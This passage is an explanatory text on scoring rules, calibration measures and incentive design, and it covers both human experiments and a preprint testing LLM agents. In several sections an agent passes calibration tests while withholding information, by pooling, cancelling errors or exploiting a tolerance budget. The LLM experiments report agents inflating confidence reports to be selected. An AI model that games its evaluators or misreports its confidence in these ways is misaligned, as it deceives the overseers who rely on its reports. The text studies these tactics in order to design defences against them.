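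An agent that can influence the outcome may be able to lower its penalty more by changing the outcome than by forecasting well. If it can ensure that a project with q = 0.5 fails, it can report 0 and cut its expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0. The same problem arises when someone answers a multiple-choice question, states the probability that the answer is right, and earns money only for the accuracy of that probability. A person who is 60 percent sure of the best answer has an expected loss of 0.24 if they choose it and report 0.6, but can reduce that loss to 0 by choosing an obviously wrong answer and reporting 0.

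Finally, the designer has to fix the rule in advance and avoid rescaling the penalty by an amount that depends on the outcome. Meteorologists often compute a skill score by dividing a forecaster's penalty by that of a reference forecast, such as the historical average. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

The distortion can be large when there is only one project. If the reference forecast is 0.2, its Brier penalty is 0.64 after a success and 0.04 after a failure. Dividing by this penalty makes the agent's errors count sixteen times as much after a failure as after a success, so an agent that believes 0.2 minimizes its expected penalty by reporting about 0.015. Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of this hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts, because the divisor then hardly varies. Subtracting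 the reference's penalty instead of dividing by it avoids the problem, because the agent's report doesn't affect the amount subtracted.

### How people respond to these payments

In early experiments with the Brier score, which economists usually call the quadratic scoring rule, people tended to report probabilities too close to 0.5, which researchers attributed to risk aversion. Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule of 2013 was meant to solve this by using the report to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

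Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer selected a red or a blue urn, and the students had to report the probability that it was red. The screen showed them this probability, for example 8 in 10, so they could see the truthful answer. A report of m gave a 1 − (1 − m)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − m² chance if it was blue.

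Danz and colleagues told every student that an accurate report would give the best chance of winning. They varied what else the students learned about the payments, with about 60 students in each version.

| What students learned about the payments | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the probability was not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
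| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy maximizes the chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the numbers misreported about twice as often as those who didn't. When the true probability was not 0.5, more than half of their false reports lay between it and 0.5. In another version, students learned the numbers gradually from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

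The payments may explain why. With a true probability of 0.8, an honest report gives a 96 percent chance of winning if the urn is red and 36 percent if it is blue. A report of 0.7 changes these to 91 and 51 percent. Because red is four times as likely as blue, the 5-point loss outweighs the 15-point gain, and the overall chance of winning falls from 84 to 83 percent. Under the Brier score, a 0.1 error therefore lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents on an $8 prize. A report of 0.5 gives a 75 percent chance whichever urn it is, and some students wrote afterwards that they had stuck to 0.5 for that reason.

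Danz and colleagues found no sign that risk aversion explained the false reports. They also gave 162 people the same pairs of winning chances without asking what they believed, and most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the probability of red was 20 percent, about half chose a pair whose two chances were closer together than those in the best pair. So the payments themselves contributed to the false reports, apart from any confusion over how to report a probability.

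The students who knew least about the payments were the most honest, but the payment structure can't have made them so. They were probably following the instruction to be accurate. The quadratic rule did no better in an online test with 60 participants per version. For probabilities other than 0.5, 39.2 percent of reports were false when participants were given the payment numbers, compared with 25.6 percent when they weren't.

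Reports that drift towards 0.5 can also hide real differences between people. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men are more confident than women of winning a tournament. Without the numbers, men's average stated chance of coming first was 15 percentage points higher than women's, after accounting for performance. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

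Later work has mostly supported these findings. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) confirmed the drift towards the centre, though they reanalysed the original data instead of recruiting new subjects. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which uses a random draw to decide whether a person bets on the event or receives a lottery with known odds. The original team, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), conclude in their review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

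Paying for accuracy may still work better than not paying in some settings. In the earlier head-to-head experiments that Healy and Kagel list, the quadratic rule beat unpaid reporting once and tied with it once. The case for complicated payments looks weaker online. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which the binarized rule performed poorly even among people who were good with numbers. Simply asking people for their beliefs may be at least as accurate, and it costs less.

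Some of this may not apply to software agents, because a system trained on its average reward doesn't look at a table of payments and hedge between the columns. But the weak incentive near the truth comes from the scoring formula, so it affects software agents as well as people.

One remedy is to withhold the numbers, but Danz and colleagues are uneasy about incentives that work only when people can't see them. They also suggest asking a coarser question and setting the payments so that a wrong answer loses the agent more. The coordinator in the running example only needs to know whether q is at least 0.6. The designer could ask only that, and for each "yes" pay the agent 0.4 if the project succeeds and charge it 0.6 if the project fails. An agent with q = 0.7 that wrongly answers "no" loses an expected 0.1, whereas under the Brier score it would lose only about 0.01 by lowering its report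 from 0.7 to just under 0.6. But the coordinator would no longer learn the value of q for each project, so the answers would be of little use to someone with a different cut-off.

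## Charging for miscalibration alone

A Brier penalty penalizes an agent both for stating probabilities that don't match how often events happen and for failing to separate likely events from unlikely ones. A miscalibration penalty applies only to the mismatch, so an agent can withhold what it knows without being penalized, as long as its vaguer reports are right on average. This penalty can still look fairer, because an honest agent is no longer penalized for events that nobody could have predicted.

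### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose we group an agent's forecasts by the reported probability m, and let s be the share of events in a group that happen. By the same algebra as for a single belief, the average Brier loss in that group is (m − s)² + s(1 − s). Averaging over all the forecasts gives Murphy's decomposition:

Brier loss = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average of (m − s)².
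- Resolution is the average of (s − r)², where r is the base rate, the share of all the events that happen.
- Uncertainty is r(1 − r), the loss from reporting the base rate every time.

The three forecasters from the running example faced the same events, so they differ only in calibration error and resolution.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
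| Ana | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.1850 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Cleo | 0.0200 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.2050 |

The Brier score ranks Cleo above Ben. A miscalibration penalty would apply to Cleo but not to Ben, even though only Cleo's forecasts help a receiver, who can correct the overstatement.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) describes this difference in terms of refinement, which equals uncertainty minus resolution. Refinement is the lowest Brier loss achievable by relabelling the groups without splitting them. Calibration error is therefore the part of the loss that relabelling can remove, so a penalty on miscalibration alone targets what the receiver could fix for itself, given enough past data.

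### Three calibrated strategies

Suppose now that the agent knows whether each project will succeed, that 30 percent of them do, and that the coordinator funds a project if its probability of success is at least 0.5. Funding is worth q − 0.5 to the coordinator on average. The agent could use any of three strategies:

- Full disclosure: report 1 for every success and 0 for every failure.
- Pooling: report 0.5 for every success and for three in seven of the failures, and 0 for the rest. The 0.5 reports then cover 60 percent of projects, and half of those succeed.
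- Constant: always report 0.3.

| Strategy | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier loss | Projects funded | Coordinator's gain per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 30% | 0.15 |
| Pooling | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 60% | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0% | 0 |

An agent that wants funding will pool. A miscalibration penalty can't prevent this at any weight η, because pooled reports have zero calibration error. The Brier score penalizes pooling, so a heavy enough Brier penalty would deter it. Positive resolution doesn't guarantee useful forecasts either. Pooled reports separate some failures from the other projects, but this coordinator would have turned those failures down anyway.

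The same thing happens in the original running example, where the agent knows only q and the cut-off is 0.6. The agent can report q honestly when it is below 0.2 and report 0.6 for every other project. The projects reported at 0.6 have an average q of 0.6, so the reports are calibrated. The coordinator funds 80 percent of projects instead of 40 percent, and its gain falls from 0.08 per project to zero. The agent's Brier loss rises from 0.167 to 0.209, but its miscalibration cost stays at zero.

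### What a heavy miscalibration penalty achieves

Guo and Shmaya analyse this kind of penalty as a game. The sender's message is a probability distribution over the possible states, which for a yes-or-no event is just one probability. Behind each message is a true distribution, given by how often each state occurs when the sender uses that message. The miscalibration measure κ is the average distance between the two. The sender's payoff is

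V − λκ,

where V is what the sender gets from the receiver's action and λ is the cost intensity, which plays the part of η. The receiver sees the message but not the sender's strategy. In the sales version of the game, V is the probability that the receiver buys.

At λ = 0 this is cheap talk, and a receiver who wouldn't buy without information never buys. To see what a positive λ does, take the pooling strategy and measure distance as the absolute difference between probabilities. Suppose the sender is tempted to report 0.5 for a further share ε of the products, all of them failures.

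1. The 0.5 reports now cover a share 0.6 + ε of products, and successes still make up 0.3.
2. Miscalibration is 0.5(0.6 + ε) − 0.3 = 0.5ε, which costs the sender 0.5λε.
3. The sender gains ε times the probability that the receiver buys after a report of 0.5.

The sender gains nothing from the extra exaggeration if the receiver buys with probability at most λ/2 after a report of 0.5. At λ = 1, the receiver therefore buys half the time after that report, which it is willing to do because it is indifferent. At λ = 2 or more, it can buy every time, and the sender sells 60 percent of its products.

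This is the sender's commitment payoff, the most it could get by publicly binding itself to a reporting rule in advance. Full disclosure would sell only 30 percent. Guo and Shmaya prove that, in nearly all games of this kind, a high enough λ gives the sender an equilibrium payoff arbitrarily close to the commitment payoff.

In the sender's best equilibrium of the sales game, the receiver gains nothing from the forecasts at any λ, even though they are perfectly calibrated. It is indifferent between buying and not buying when it gets the message that leads to a purchase, and it doesn't buy after any other message. Raising λ increases the sender's best payoff, because the sender becomes more credible. A designer who raises this penalty to protect the coordinator could therefore end up helping only the agent.

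Other equilibria exist, including one in which the sender always reports the base rate and the receiver ignores the report. Guo and Shmaya find that one unconvincing at high λ, because a false claim of certain success would draw so large a penalty that the receiver ought to believe such a claim if it arrived. They show that applying this reasoning consistently leaves the sender only the strategies that earn its commitment payoff, provided that the penalty for even small miscalibrations is proportional to their size.

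High penalties have a different effect in models with lying costs, such as Kartik's. The sender in those models typically has to name one state, so it can avoid the penalty only by revealing everything it knows. Guo and Shmaya's sender can also avoid it by making a vague but true statement. A designer could rule out vague statements by accepting only reports of 0 and 1, but this works only if agents know the outcome, because an honest agent with q = 0.7 would have no accurate report to make.

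### Why penalties can produce bolder claims

When λ is low, the sender may do better with messages that are further apart. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, buying a product gives the receiver −2, −1 or 1, with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8. The sender recommends some products and not others. Two ways of doing this honestly are:

| | Mild recommendation | Bold recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended products | 1/2 worth −1, 1/2 worth 1 | 1/5 worth −2, 1/5 worth −1, 3/5 worth 1 |
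| Other products | 1/2 worth −2, 1/2 worth −1 | all worth −1 |
| Share recommended | 75% | 62.5% |
| Distance between the two messages | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of purchase after a recommendation, at λ = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Sender's payoff at λ = 1 | 0.375 | 0.500 |

Both sets of recommended products are worth zero on average, so the receiver is just willing to buy. If the sender adds a few more products to a recommendation, they come from the other group. The further apart the groups are, the more each extra product distorts the recommendation and the larger the sender's penalty. The receiver can therefore trust the bold recommendation more often. Once λ reaches 2, the receiver can always trust the mild recommendation, which the sender prefers because it covers more products.

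Guo and Shmaya compare this to Airbnb's "superhost" label, which requires hosts to cancel less than 1 percent of bookings. Two guests who both had a recent cancellation could reasonably suspect the label was wrong, but a looser standard would be harder to challenge. With only two outcomes, as in the pooling example, the messages of 0 and 0.5 are already as far apart as they can be, so a lower λ only makes the receiver buy less often.

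The shape of the penalty can also push reports upwards. If the penalty is smooth, a very small exaggeration incurs almost no penalty, so a perfectly calibrated sender always wants to exaggerate a little. Guo and Shmaya show this for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the squared calibration error in Murphy's decomposition has the same property. Suppose the sender uses some report m above 0.5 for the pooled group, in which half the products are good. With a squared penalty, adding a small share ε of bad products to the group adds λ(m² − 0.25)ε to the penalty and gains the sender ε if the receiver always buys. The sender stops adding bad products at this point only if the two amounts are equal, which requires m² = 0.25 + 1/λ. At λ = 10, the sender reports 0.59 for the group, and the receiver buys because it knows that a report of 0.59 means half the products are good.

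In that equilibrium, the overstatement means that further exaggeration would incur a large penalty. Guo and Shmaya suggest that Redfin's overstated "hot home" label fits this pattern, though poor estimates would explain the overstatement just as well.

### Persuading within a calibration test

A designer might replace the penalty with a rule that the coordinator ignores any agent whose record is not calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* shows that, in the long run, a sender that knows the true probabilities can pass such a test by blurring its honest forecasts in any way that makes each reported number the average of the true probabilities behind it. Its best payoff is then the same as if it had committed to a reporting rule in advance.

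The paper illustrates this with weather that stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. Over ten days, honest forecasts of an 80 or 20 percent chance of rain pass the test. Forecasts of 60 and 40 percent also pass, because it rains on three of the five days given 60 percent and two of the five given 40 percent. Forecasts of 100 and 0 percent fail. A forecaster can therefore pass while pretending to know less than it does, but not while claiming to know more.

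A forecaster can gain by pretending to know less. The paper describes a financial app that gains reputation from precise forecasts, but whose users leave sooner once they have a precise answer. Its best strategy is to send accurate forecasts that are less precise than its honest ones. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass the calibration test in the long run. If the receiver drops the test and learns from its own past losses instead, the sender can still do at least as well as under the test, and sometimes better.

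Any real test has to allow some error, and the sender can use that allowance too. *Persuasive Calibration* treats it as a budget. The average absolute gap between report and frequency may not exceed ε, and the receiver takes reports at face value as long as the gap stays within that limit. In the three-strategy example, a budget of 0.05 lets the agent report 0.5 for 70 percent of projects instead of 60 percent. Only 43 percent of those succeed, so the coordinator loses 0.05 per project, which equals the budget.

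In general, when the sender's payoff depends only on the report, its best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is accurate in between. *Persuasive Calibration* points out that ordinary neural networks often show a similar pattern, so a designer who sees it can't conclude that the agent is trying to persuade. The paper also constructs a case in which the receiver does strictly better when the sender has a small miscalibration budget than when it must be perfectly calibrated.

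### When the measure itself rewards misreporting

So far the sender has had a reason to mislead the receiver. Common calibration measures can make an agent misreport even without such a reason, because the designer has to estimate calibration from a limited sample. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between each reported probability and how often the event happens when the agent reports that probability.

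*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecaster knows them. If it reports them exactly, no two reports are the same, so each group contains a single event that either happens or doesn't. The gap between report and outcome is at least 1/3 in every group. A forecaster that always reports 0.5 has one large group and an error close to zero.

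Sorting similar reports into bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent in the running example forecasts 100 projects and the designer uses ten equal bins. An honest agent has about ten projects in each bin, where chance moves the success rate by about 10 percentage points on average, so its expected calibration error is about 0.10. An agent that always reports 0.5 puts all 100 projects in one bin, and its expected error is about 0.04. Larger samples shrink both errors, but the constant forecast's error stays smaller.

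Hartline and colleagues remove this advantage by changing how they combine the bins. In each bin, they subtract the number of events that happened from the sum of the reports and square the difference. They then add the squares and divide by the square of the total number of forecasts. Because the variances of independent outcomes add up, chance contributes the same expected amount however the agent distributes its reports among bins. The rest of the expected error comes from the gap between reports and true probabilities, which is zero for an honest agent. For the 100 projects, the expected error is about 0.0017 for honest reports and 0.0025 for a constant 0.5.

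The recommended version, averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the reports into two bins at a cut between 0 and 1 and averages the calibration error over all possible cuts. Only honest reporting minimizes its expected value over a random sample of cases.

This removes the reward for uninformative reports, but it adds almost no reward for informative ones. A good calibration measure is complete, meaning it approaches zero for any calibrated forecaster as the sample grows. A constant forecast at the base rate is calibrated, so its error must approach zero too. With 10,000 projects, the gap between 0.0017 and 0.0025 shrinks to less than 0.00001, and an agent with anything to gain from pooling would ignore it.

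*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to questions with several possible answers. It also warns that when a language model chooses an answer and states its confidence in it, applying a truthful yes-or-no measure to that confidence doesn't make the combination truthful.

The problem is harder when the agent learns each outcome before it makes the next forecast. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes events that arrive in groups of three: a fair coin toss, then an event that never happens, then one that always does. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 groups, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 4, and the calibration measure penalizes the forecaster for that difference.

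A strategic forecaster can cancel out its calibration error. If the coin lands heads, it reports 0.5 for the event it knows won't happen. If the coin lands tails, it reports 0.5 for the event it knows will. Exactly half of its 0.5 reports then come true, so its calibration error is zero. It does this by claiming ignorance about something it is certain of, which doubles its Brier loss.

Haghtalab and colleagues found that all the existing calibration measures they examined had flaws of this kind. Proper scoring rules don't, but they aren't complete, since even a perfect forecaster of coin tosses has a Brier loss of 0.25. The measure Haghtalab and colleagues propose scores a random selection of the forecasts. The forecaster doesn't know which past errors will count, so it can't reliably cancel them, and honest reporting comes within a constant factor of the best possible score. *Truthful Calibration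 Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) improves on that factor but also shows that no measure in this setting can be exactly truthful while approaching zero for calibrated forecasters and staying bounded away from zero for miscalibrated ones.

A designer who wants to penalize calibration error should therefore collect a whole batch of reports before revealing any outcomes. The exact guarantee can then be achieved, provided the outcomes are independent.

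### Requiring good scores under every proper rule

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a designer who doesn't know how people will use the forecasts is right to worry that the Brier score is the wrong choice for some of them. In its example, half of the events happen, and a forecaster who reports only 0 or 1 is right 80 percent of the time. The forecaster's Brier loss is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always reporting 0.5.

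One user has to bet on every event. Betting that it will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and betting against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. The user earns 0.4 per event by always betting that it will happen, but only 0.3 by following the forecasts, because events with a forecast of 0 happen 20 percent of the time and betting against them loses on average.

U-calibration error guards against this by comparing the forecaster's total loss with that of someone who always reports the base rate, under whichever bounded proper score makes the forecaster compare worst. If the error is small, no user does much worse by trusting the forecasts than by relying on the base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this error is at most four times the ordinary calibration error, so calibrated forecasts give every user this guarantee. They also show that the largest error found by checking decision cut-offs one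 at a time is at least half the U-calibration error.

But the comparison is with the base rate, so a forecaster like Ben, who always reports the base rate, has a U-calibration error of zero. The measure shows that the forecasts won't hurt users, but a designer needs something else to show that they help.

Foster and Hart examine the two parts of the score, calibration and refinement, under different scoring rules. If a forecaster's squared calibration error approaches zero, so does its calibration error under every bounded proper score. Refinement doesn't carry over between rules in the same way. They compare two perfectly calibrated forecasters over ten events, five of which happen. The last two columns here apply the two forecasters' predictions to a coordinator that gains q − c from funding a project.

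| Reports | Brier loss | Coordinator's gain, c = 0.6 | Coordinator's gain, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 five times, 0.8 five times | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 twice, 0.5 six times, 1 twice | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The forecasts with the lower Brier loss are less useful to a coordinator with a cut-off of 0.6. Foster and Hart find that another proper rule, the spherical score, also reverses the Brier ranking. A designer who knows the coordinator's cut-off should therefore measure the forecasts' value at that cut-off and not rely on resolution alone.

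They also study calibeating, a way for a coordinator to repair a forecaster's calibration without the forecaster's cooperation. The simplest version replaces each forecast with the average outcome from past occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, the corrected forecasts have a Brier loss no higher than the original forecaster's refinement, and a similar guarantee holds for every proper score that changes smoothly enough with the report. Calibeating would turn Cleo's forecasts into Ana's but leave Ben's unchanged.

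### Detecting calibrated forecasts that no longer inform

For a calibrated agent, the share of events that happen in each group equals the report, so resolution is the variance of the reports. In the three-strategy example, the variance is 0.21 for full disclosure, 0.06 for pooling and 0 for the constant report. A designer can track the variance without waiting for outcomes. If it falls during training while calibration stays good, the agent's reports are separating the events less.

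The questions may also have become harder. To rule this out, the designer can ask successive versions of the agent the same questions, keeping the outcomes out of the training data. The designer also needs to keep checking calibration, because an agent could increase the variance by reporting extreme numbers at random.

Once outcomes are available, the designer can estimate resolution directly, but chance alone makes the estimate positive on average, even for worthless reports. With k groups, n forecasts and a base rate of r, the average estimate for worthless reports is about (k − 1)r(1 − r)/n. For ten groups and 200 projects with a base rate of 0.5, this is 0.011. The estimate for honest reports in the running example would be a little over 0.08, so the two are easy to tell apart.

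Pooling leaves a more specific trace, because many reports sit at or just above the coordinator's cut-off. In the running example, 80 percent of the reports would be exactly 0.6, whereas honest reports would be spread evenly. Such a cluster doesn't prove pooling, since an agent may really have many borderline projects. The designer can check by looking for differences among the projects in the cluster.

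Checking whether a calibrated agent's reports leave out information requires a second forecaster with access to the same information, such as a copy of the agent from before it had anything to gain from funding. The designer takes all the projects that the agent rated 0.6 and sorts them by the second forecaster's reports. If the projects that the second forecaster rated higher succeed more often, the agent's reports left out available information. When the agent reports 0.6 for every project with a success probability q from 0.2 to 1, a second forecaster that reported q honestly would cut the Brier loss on those projects from 0.24 to 0.19. If the success rates don't differ, either the projects are alike or the second forecaster can't tell them apart, so the designer should first confirm that the second forecaster can separate successes from failures on other projects.

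## Setting the penalty against the gain from being believed

Even under a proper score, the agent in the running example weighs the penalty for exaggerating against B, the 0.04 it gains when the coordinator funds its project.

### The range of profitable misreports

Suppose the designer uses a Brier penalty with weight η, and the coordinator funds every project with a report of at least 0.6. An agent whose belief is 0.6 − d has to overstate it by d to win funding. This adds ηd² to its expected penalty and brings it B, so the claim pays whenever

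d < √(B/η).

With B = 0.04 and η = 1, the right side is 0.2, so agents with beliefs from 0.4 up to 0.6 all report 0.6. Those with beliefs below 0.4 report honestly, because the penalty for exaggerating would exceed 0.04.

The coordinator loses d on each project it funds by mistake. Its average loss over all projects is B/(2η), as long as the range doesn't extend below a belief of 0.

| Penalty weight (η) | Largest profitable exaggeration | Beliefs that falsely claim 0.6 | Coordinator's gain per project |
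|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.0798 |

Multiplying the weight by 100 only divides the range by 10, and no finite weight eliminates it. An agent gets the full gain from funding as soon as its report reaches the cut-off, while the penalty for a small exaggeration shrinks with the square of the exaggeration, so an agent whose belief is close enough to 0.6 always gains by exaggerating. The log score has the same weakness, leaving a range of about 0.14 at η = 1.

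This hardly matters in the running example at η = 4, because few projects lie just below 0.6 and funding them loses little. It matters more when agents compete for a limited number of places, because the cut-off is then a rival's report, and most agents will be close to it if they are similar.

A heavy penalty also makes rewards erratic. At η = 100, an honest agent with q = 0.6 loses 16 if its project succeeds and 36 if it fails. The difference of 20 is due only to luck, and it is 500 times the gain that the penalty is supposed to offset.

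These figures assume the coordinator takes reports at face value. A coordinator that expects inflated reports could raise its cut-off, but agents would then change their reports too.

### Smoothing the decision

The coordinator can remove the jump at 0.6 by funding each project with a probability that rises gradually with the report. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) discusses this option for experts who care about the decision. Its drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes choose the worse option.

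Suppose the chance of funding rises evenly from 0 at a report of 0.5 to 1 at a report of 0.7. Adding 0.01 to a report in this range raises the chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.002 to the agent. With η = 1, once the agent has exaggerated by 0.1, exaggerating by another 0.01 adds 0.002 to the penalty, so the agent stops there.

The coordinator's gain rises from 0.060 per project to 0.074. If the agents were honest, the gain would be 0.078 under the random rule instead of 0.080, so the smoothing itself reduces it only slightly. But the agents still exaggerate somewhat, because a small exaggeration barely raises the Brier penalty and any upward slope in the chance of funding rewards it.

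### Subtracting the gain

Boutilier's main proposal is to subtract from an expert's score whatever the expert gains from the decision. In his example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like the mayor to choose the hall. If the mayor deducts the forecaster's benefit from the forecaster's pay whenever she chooses the hall, the forecaster has nothing to gain by exaggerating the chance of rain.

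In the running example, the agent's total reward becomes

B × funded − B × funded − η(m − y)²,

where "funded" is 1 if the coordinator funds the project and 0 if not. Only the proper score remains, so honesty is optimal at any positive η. Boutilier proves that in his model a payment rule makes honesty optimal only if it has this form, a proper score minus the expert's gain from the decision. The expert doesn't need to know the cut-off in advance, because the deduction depends only on the decision that the coordinator actually makes.

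If the gain is a bonus that the designer wrote into the reward, subtracting it is the same as leaving the bonus out. If the gain comes from elsewhere, such as another part of the agent's objective, the designer has to estimate it, which is harder.

A small error in estimating the gain still leaves a wide range for exaggeration. If the designer subtracts 0.038 instead of 0.04, a gain of 0.002 remains, and with η = 1 agents will exaggerate by up to √0.002, or about 0.045. A 5 percent error thus leaves 22 percent of the original range. If the designer subtracts too much, agents just above 0.6 will report slightly less to avoid funding. Boutilier derives bounds of the same square-root form for the general case.

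The designer could try to infer the gain from the agents' behaviour. If agents with beliefs between 0.6 − d and 0.6 all claim 0.6, the success rate of projects with that report will be about 0.6 − d/2. A success rate of 0.5 implies that d is 0.2 and B is 0.04. This method assumes that the agents respond optimally and that their beliefs are evenly spread. It also needs a lot of data. Even with 10,000 reports of exactly 0.6, the standard error of the estimate of B would be about 0.004, or 10 percent of B.

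An agent that can decline to report may do so once its gain is gone. Boutilier solves this by raising the payments until the expert expects at least as much from an honest report as from its favourite decision. Here, a fixed payment of 0.29 per report would be enough at η = 1, because an honest agent's expected penalty never exceeds 0.25. The payment doesn't affect what the agent reports, and a designer can leave it out if the agent can't abstain.

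### Charging for what selection costs others

Boutilier also points out that a score needs to be steep only near the cut-off, because misreports elsewhere don't change the decision. One way to do this is to give the agent a share in the result. Suppose a funded agent receives 1 if its project succeeds and pays 0.6 for the funding, which is the value the coordinator could have got by using the money elsewhere. An agent that believes its project has a 0.6 − d chance of success then loses d on average by winning funding, in addition to the Brier score penalty of d².

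This narrows the range even if the designer doesn't subtract B. At η = 1, exaggerating by d yields a net gain only if d + d² is less than 0.04, so the largest exaggeration that does so falls from 0.2 to about 0.039. If the designer subtracts B with a 5 percent error, that maximum falls from 0.045 to 0.002.

When agents compete for places, the price of a place should be what the others lose by not having it. Economists call this a Clarke pivot charge. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* combines such a charge with Boutilier's subtraction, a proper score and occasional checks on outcomes, under the name audited pivot scoring. After the subtraction, each agent's reward is

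(audited/ε) × [x × y + η(1 − (m − y)²)] − pivot charge.

- x is the value of the agent's place. In the web-search experiments, first place is worth 1, second place is worth 0.63, and an agent that misses out gets 0.
- ε is the chance that the platform audits the agent, meaning that it checks y. "Audited" is 1 if this happens and 0 if not. Dividing by ε keeps the expected reward the same at any audit rate.
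- The pivot charge is the total value, based on their reports, that the other agents could have had without this agent, minus what they have with it.

Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.5 takes second place from a rival that reported 0.6. Its pivot charge is 0.63 × 0.6, or 0.378, and its expected credit for the outcome is 0.63 × 0.5, or 0.315. Its expected loss is therefore 0.063, plus at least 0.01 from the Brier score. The preprint proves that an honest report is the agent's only best response, whatever the others report.

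The platform has to audit losing candidates as well as winning ones. If the coordinator in the running example scored only the projects it funded, an agent with q = 0.7 would face an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 for reporting honestly. It would rather report less than 0.6, giving up its gain of 0.04 to avoid the penalty.

### How language-model agents responded

The preprint tested these incentives on groups of six agents, two each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The main test used 200 queries. For each query, every agent had found material on the web, and the platform selected the two agents that reported the highest confidence in the relevance of their material. The experimenters recorded each agent's confidence before mentioning any incentive and treated that as the agent's belief. They then described a payoff and asked for a final report.

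In a second version, the agents could also use a tool that listed the expected payoff of each available report. The tool didn't mark the best one, and the agents still chose what to submit.

| Payoff | Tool | Average gap between report and belief | Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off | Queries with the same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.185 | 0% | – |
| Gain from selection | No | 0.387 | 95.8% | – |
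| Gain and Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% | – |
| Gain and Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Brier score, gain subtracted | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Eligible agents are those whose beliefs were too low for selection. Merely asking again moved reports by 0.185 on average, so the incentive's effect is most fairly measured against that neutral condition. The gain from selection raised reports by 0.218 (95 percent confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249). Adding the Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070 (0.053 to 0.088), but about half of the eligible agents still crossed the cut-off.

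The Brier score was unlikely to prevent this. Selection was worth 1 and η was 1, so the profitable range was √(1/1) = 1, which covers every possible belief. The half of the agents that didn't cross passed up a gain. When the tool showed the agents what each report was worth, more of them crossed. A badly set penalty can therefore be less effective on a model that is better at working out its payoffs. We can't tell from the experiment how these models would respond to a penalty that was large compared with the gain.

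Subtracting the gain nearly eliminated the misreporting, but much of this was due to the tool. It calculated payoffs from the recorded belief, so an agent only had to find the largest number in a list. Agents still missed the best report 6 percent of the time when the designer only subtracted the gain, and 13 percent of the time under audited pivot scoring. Subtracting the gain alone also reproduced the honest selection more often, by 7 percentage points.

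The pivot charge has an advantage over subtraction alone when the platform misjudges the gain from being believed. In a test of both schemes, a program that picked the report with the highest expected payoff replaced the models' choices. With correct payoffs, both schemes recovered the honest selection every time. When the platform misjudged the gain by 5 percent, subtraction alone recovered the honest selection for about 15 percent of queries, and audited pivot scoring did so for 46.5 percent.

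The earlier arithmetic helps to explain both failures. If the platform underestimates the gain by 0.05, subtraction alone leaves a range of √0.05, or 0.22. With the pivot charge, an agent competing for second place profits only if 0.63d + d² is less than 0.05, which narrows its range to about 0.07. Similar agents may still be within 0.07 of each other.

Random errors in the payoff calculation had a similar effect. With a standard deviation of 0.05, they changed the selection in 18.6 percent of cases under subtraction alone and 11.2 percent under audited pivot scoring. Subtraction alone matched the lower rate only when its Brier weight was near 8, which makes the variance from auditing the score 64 times as high.

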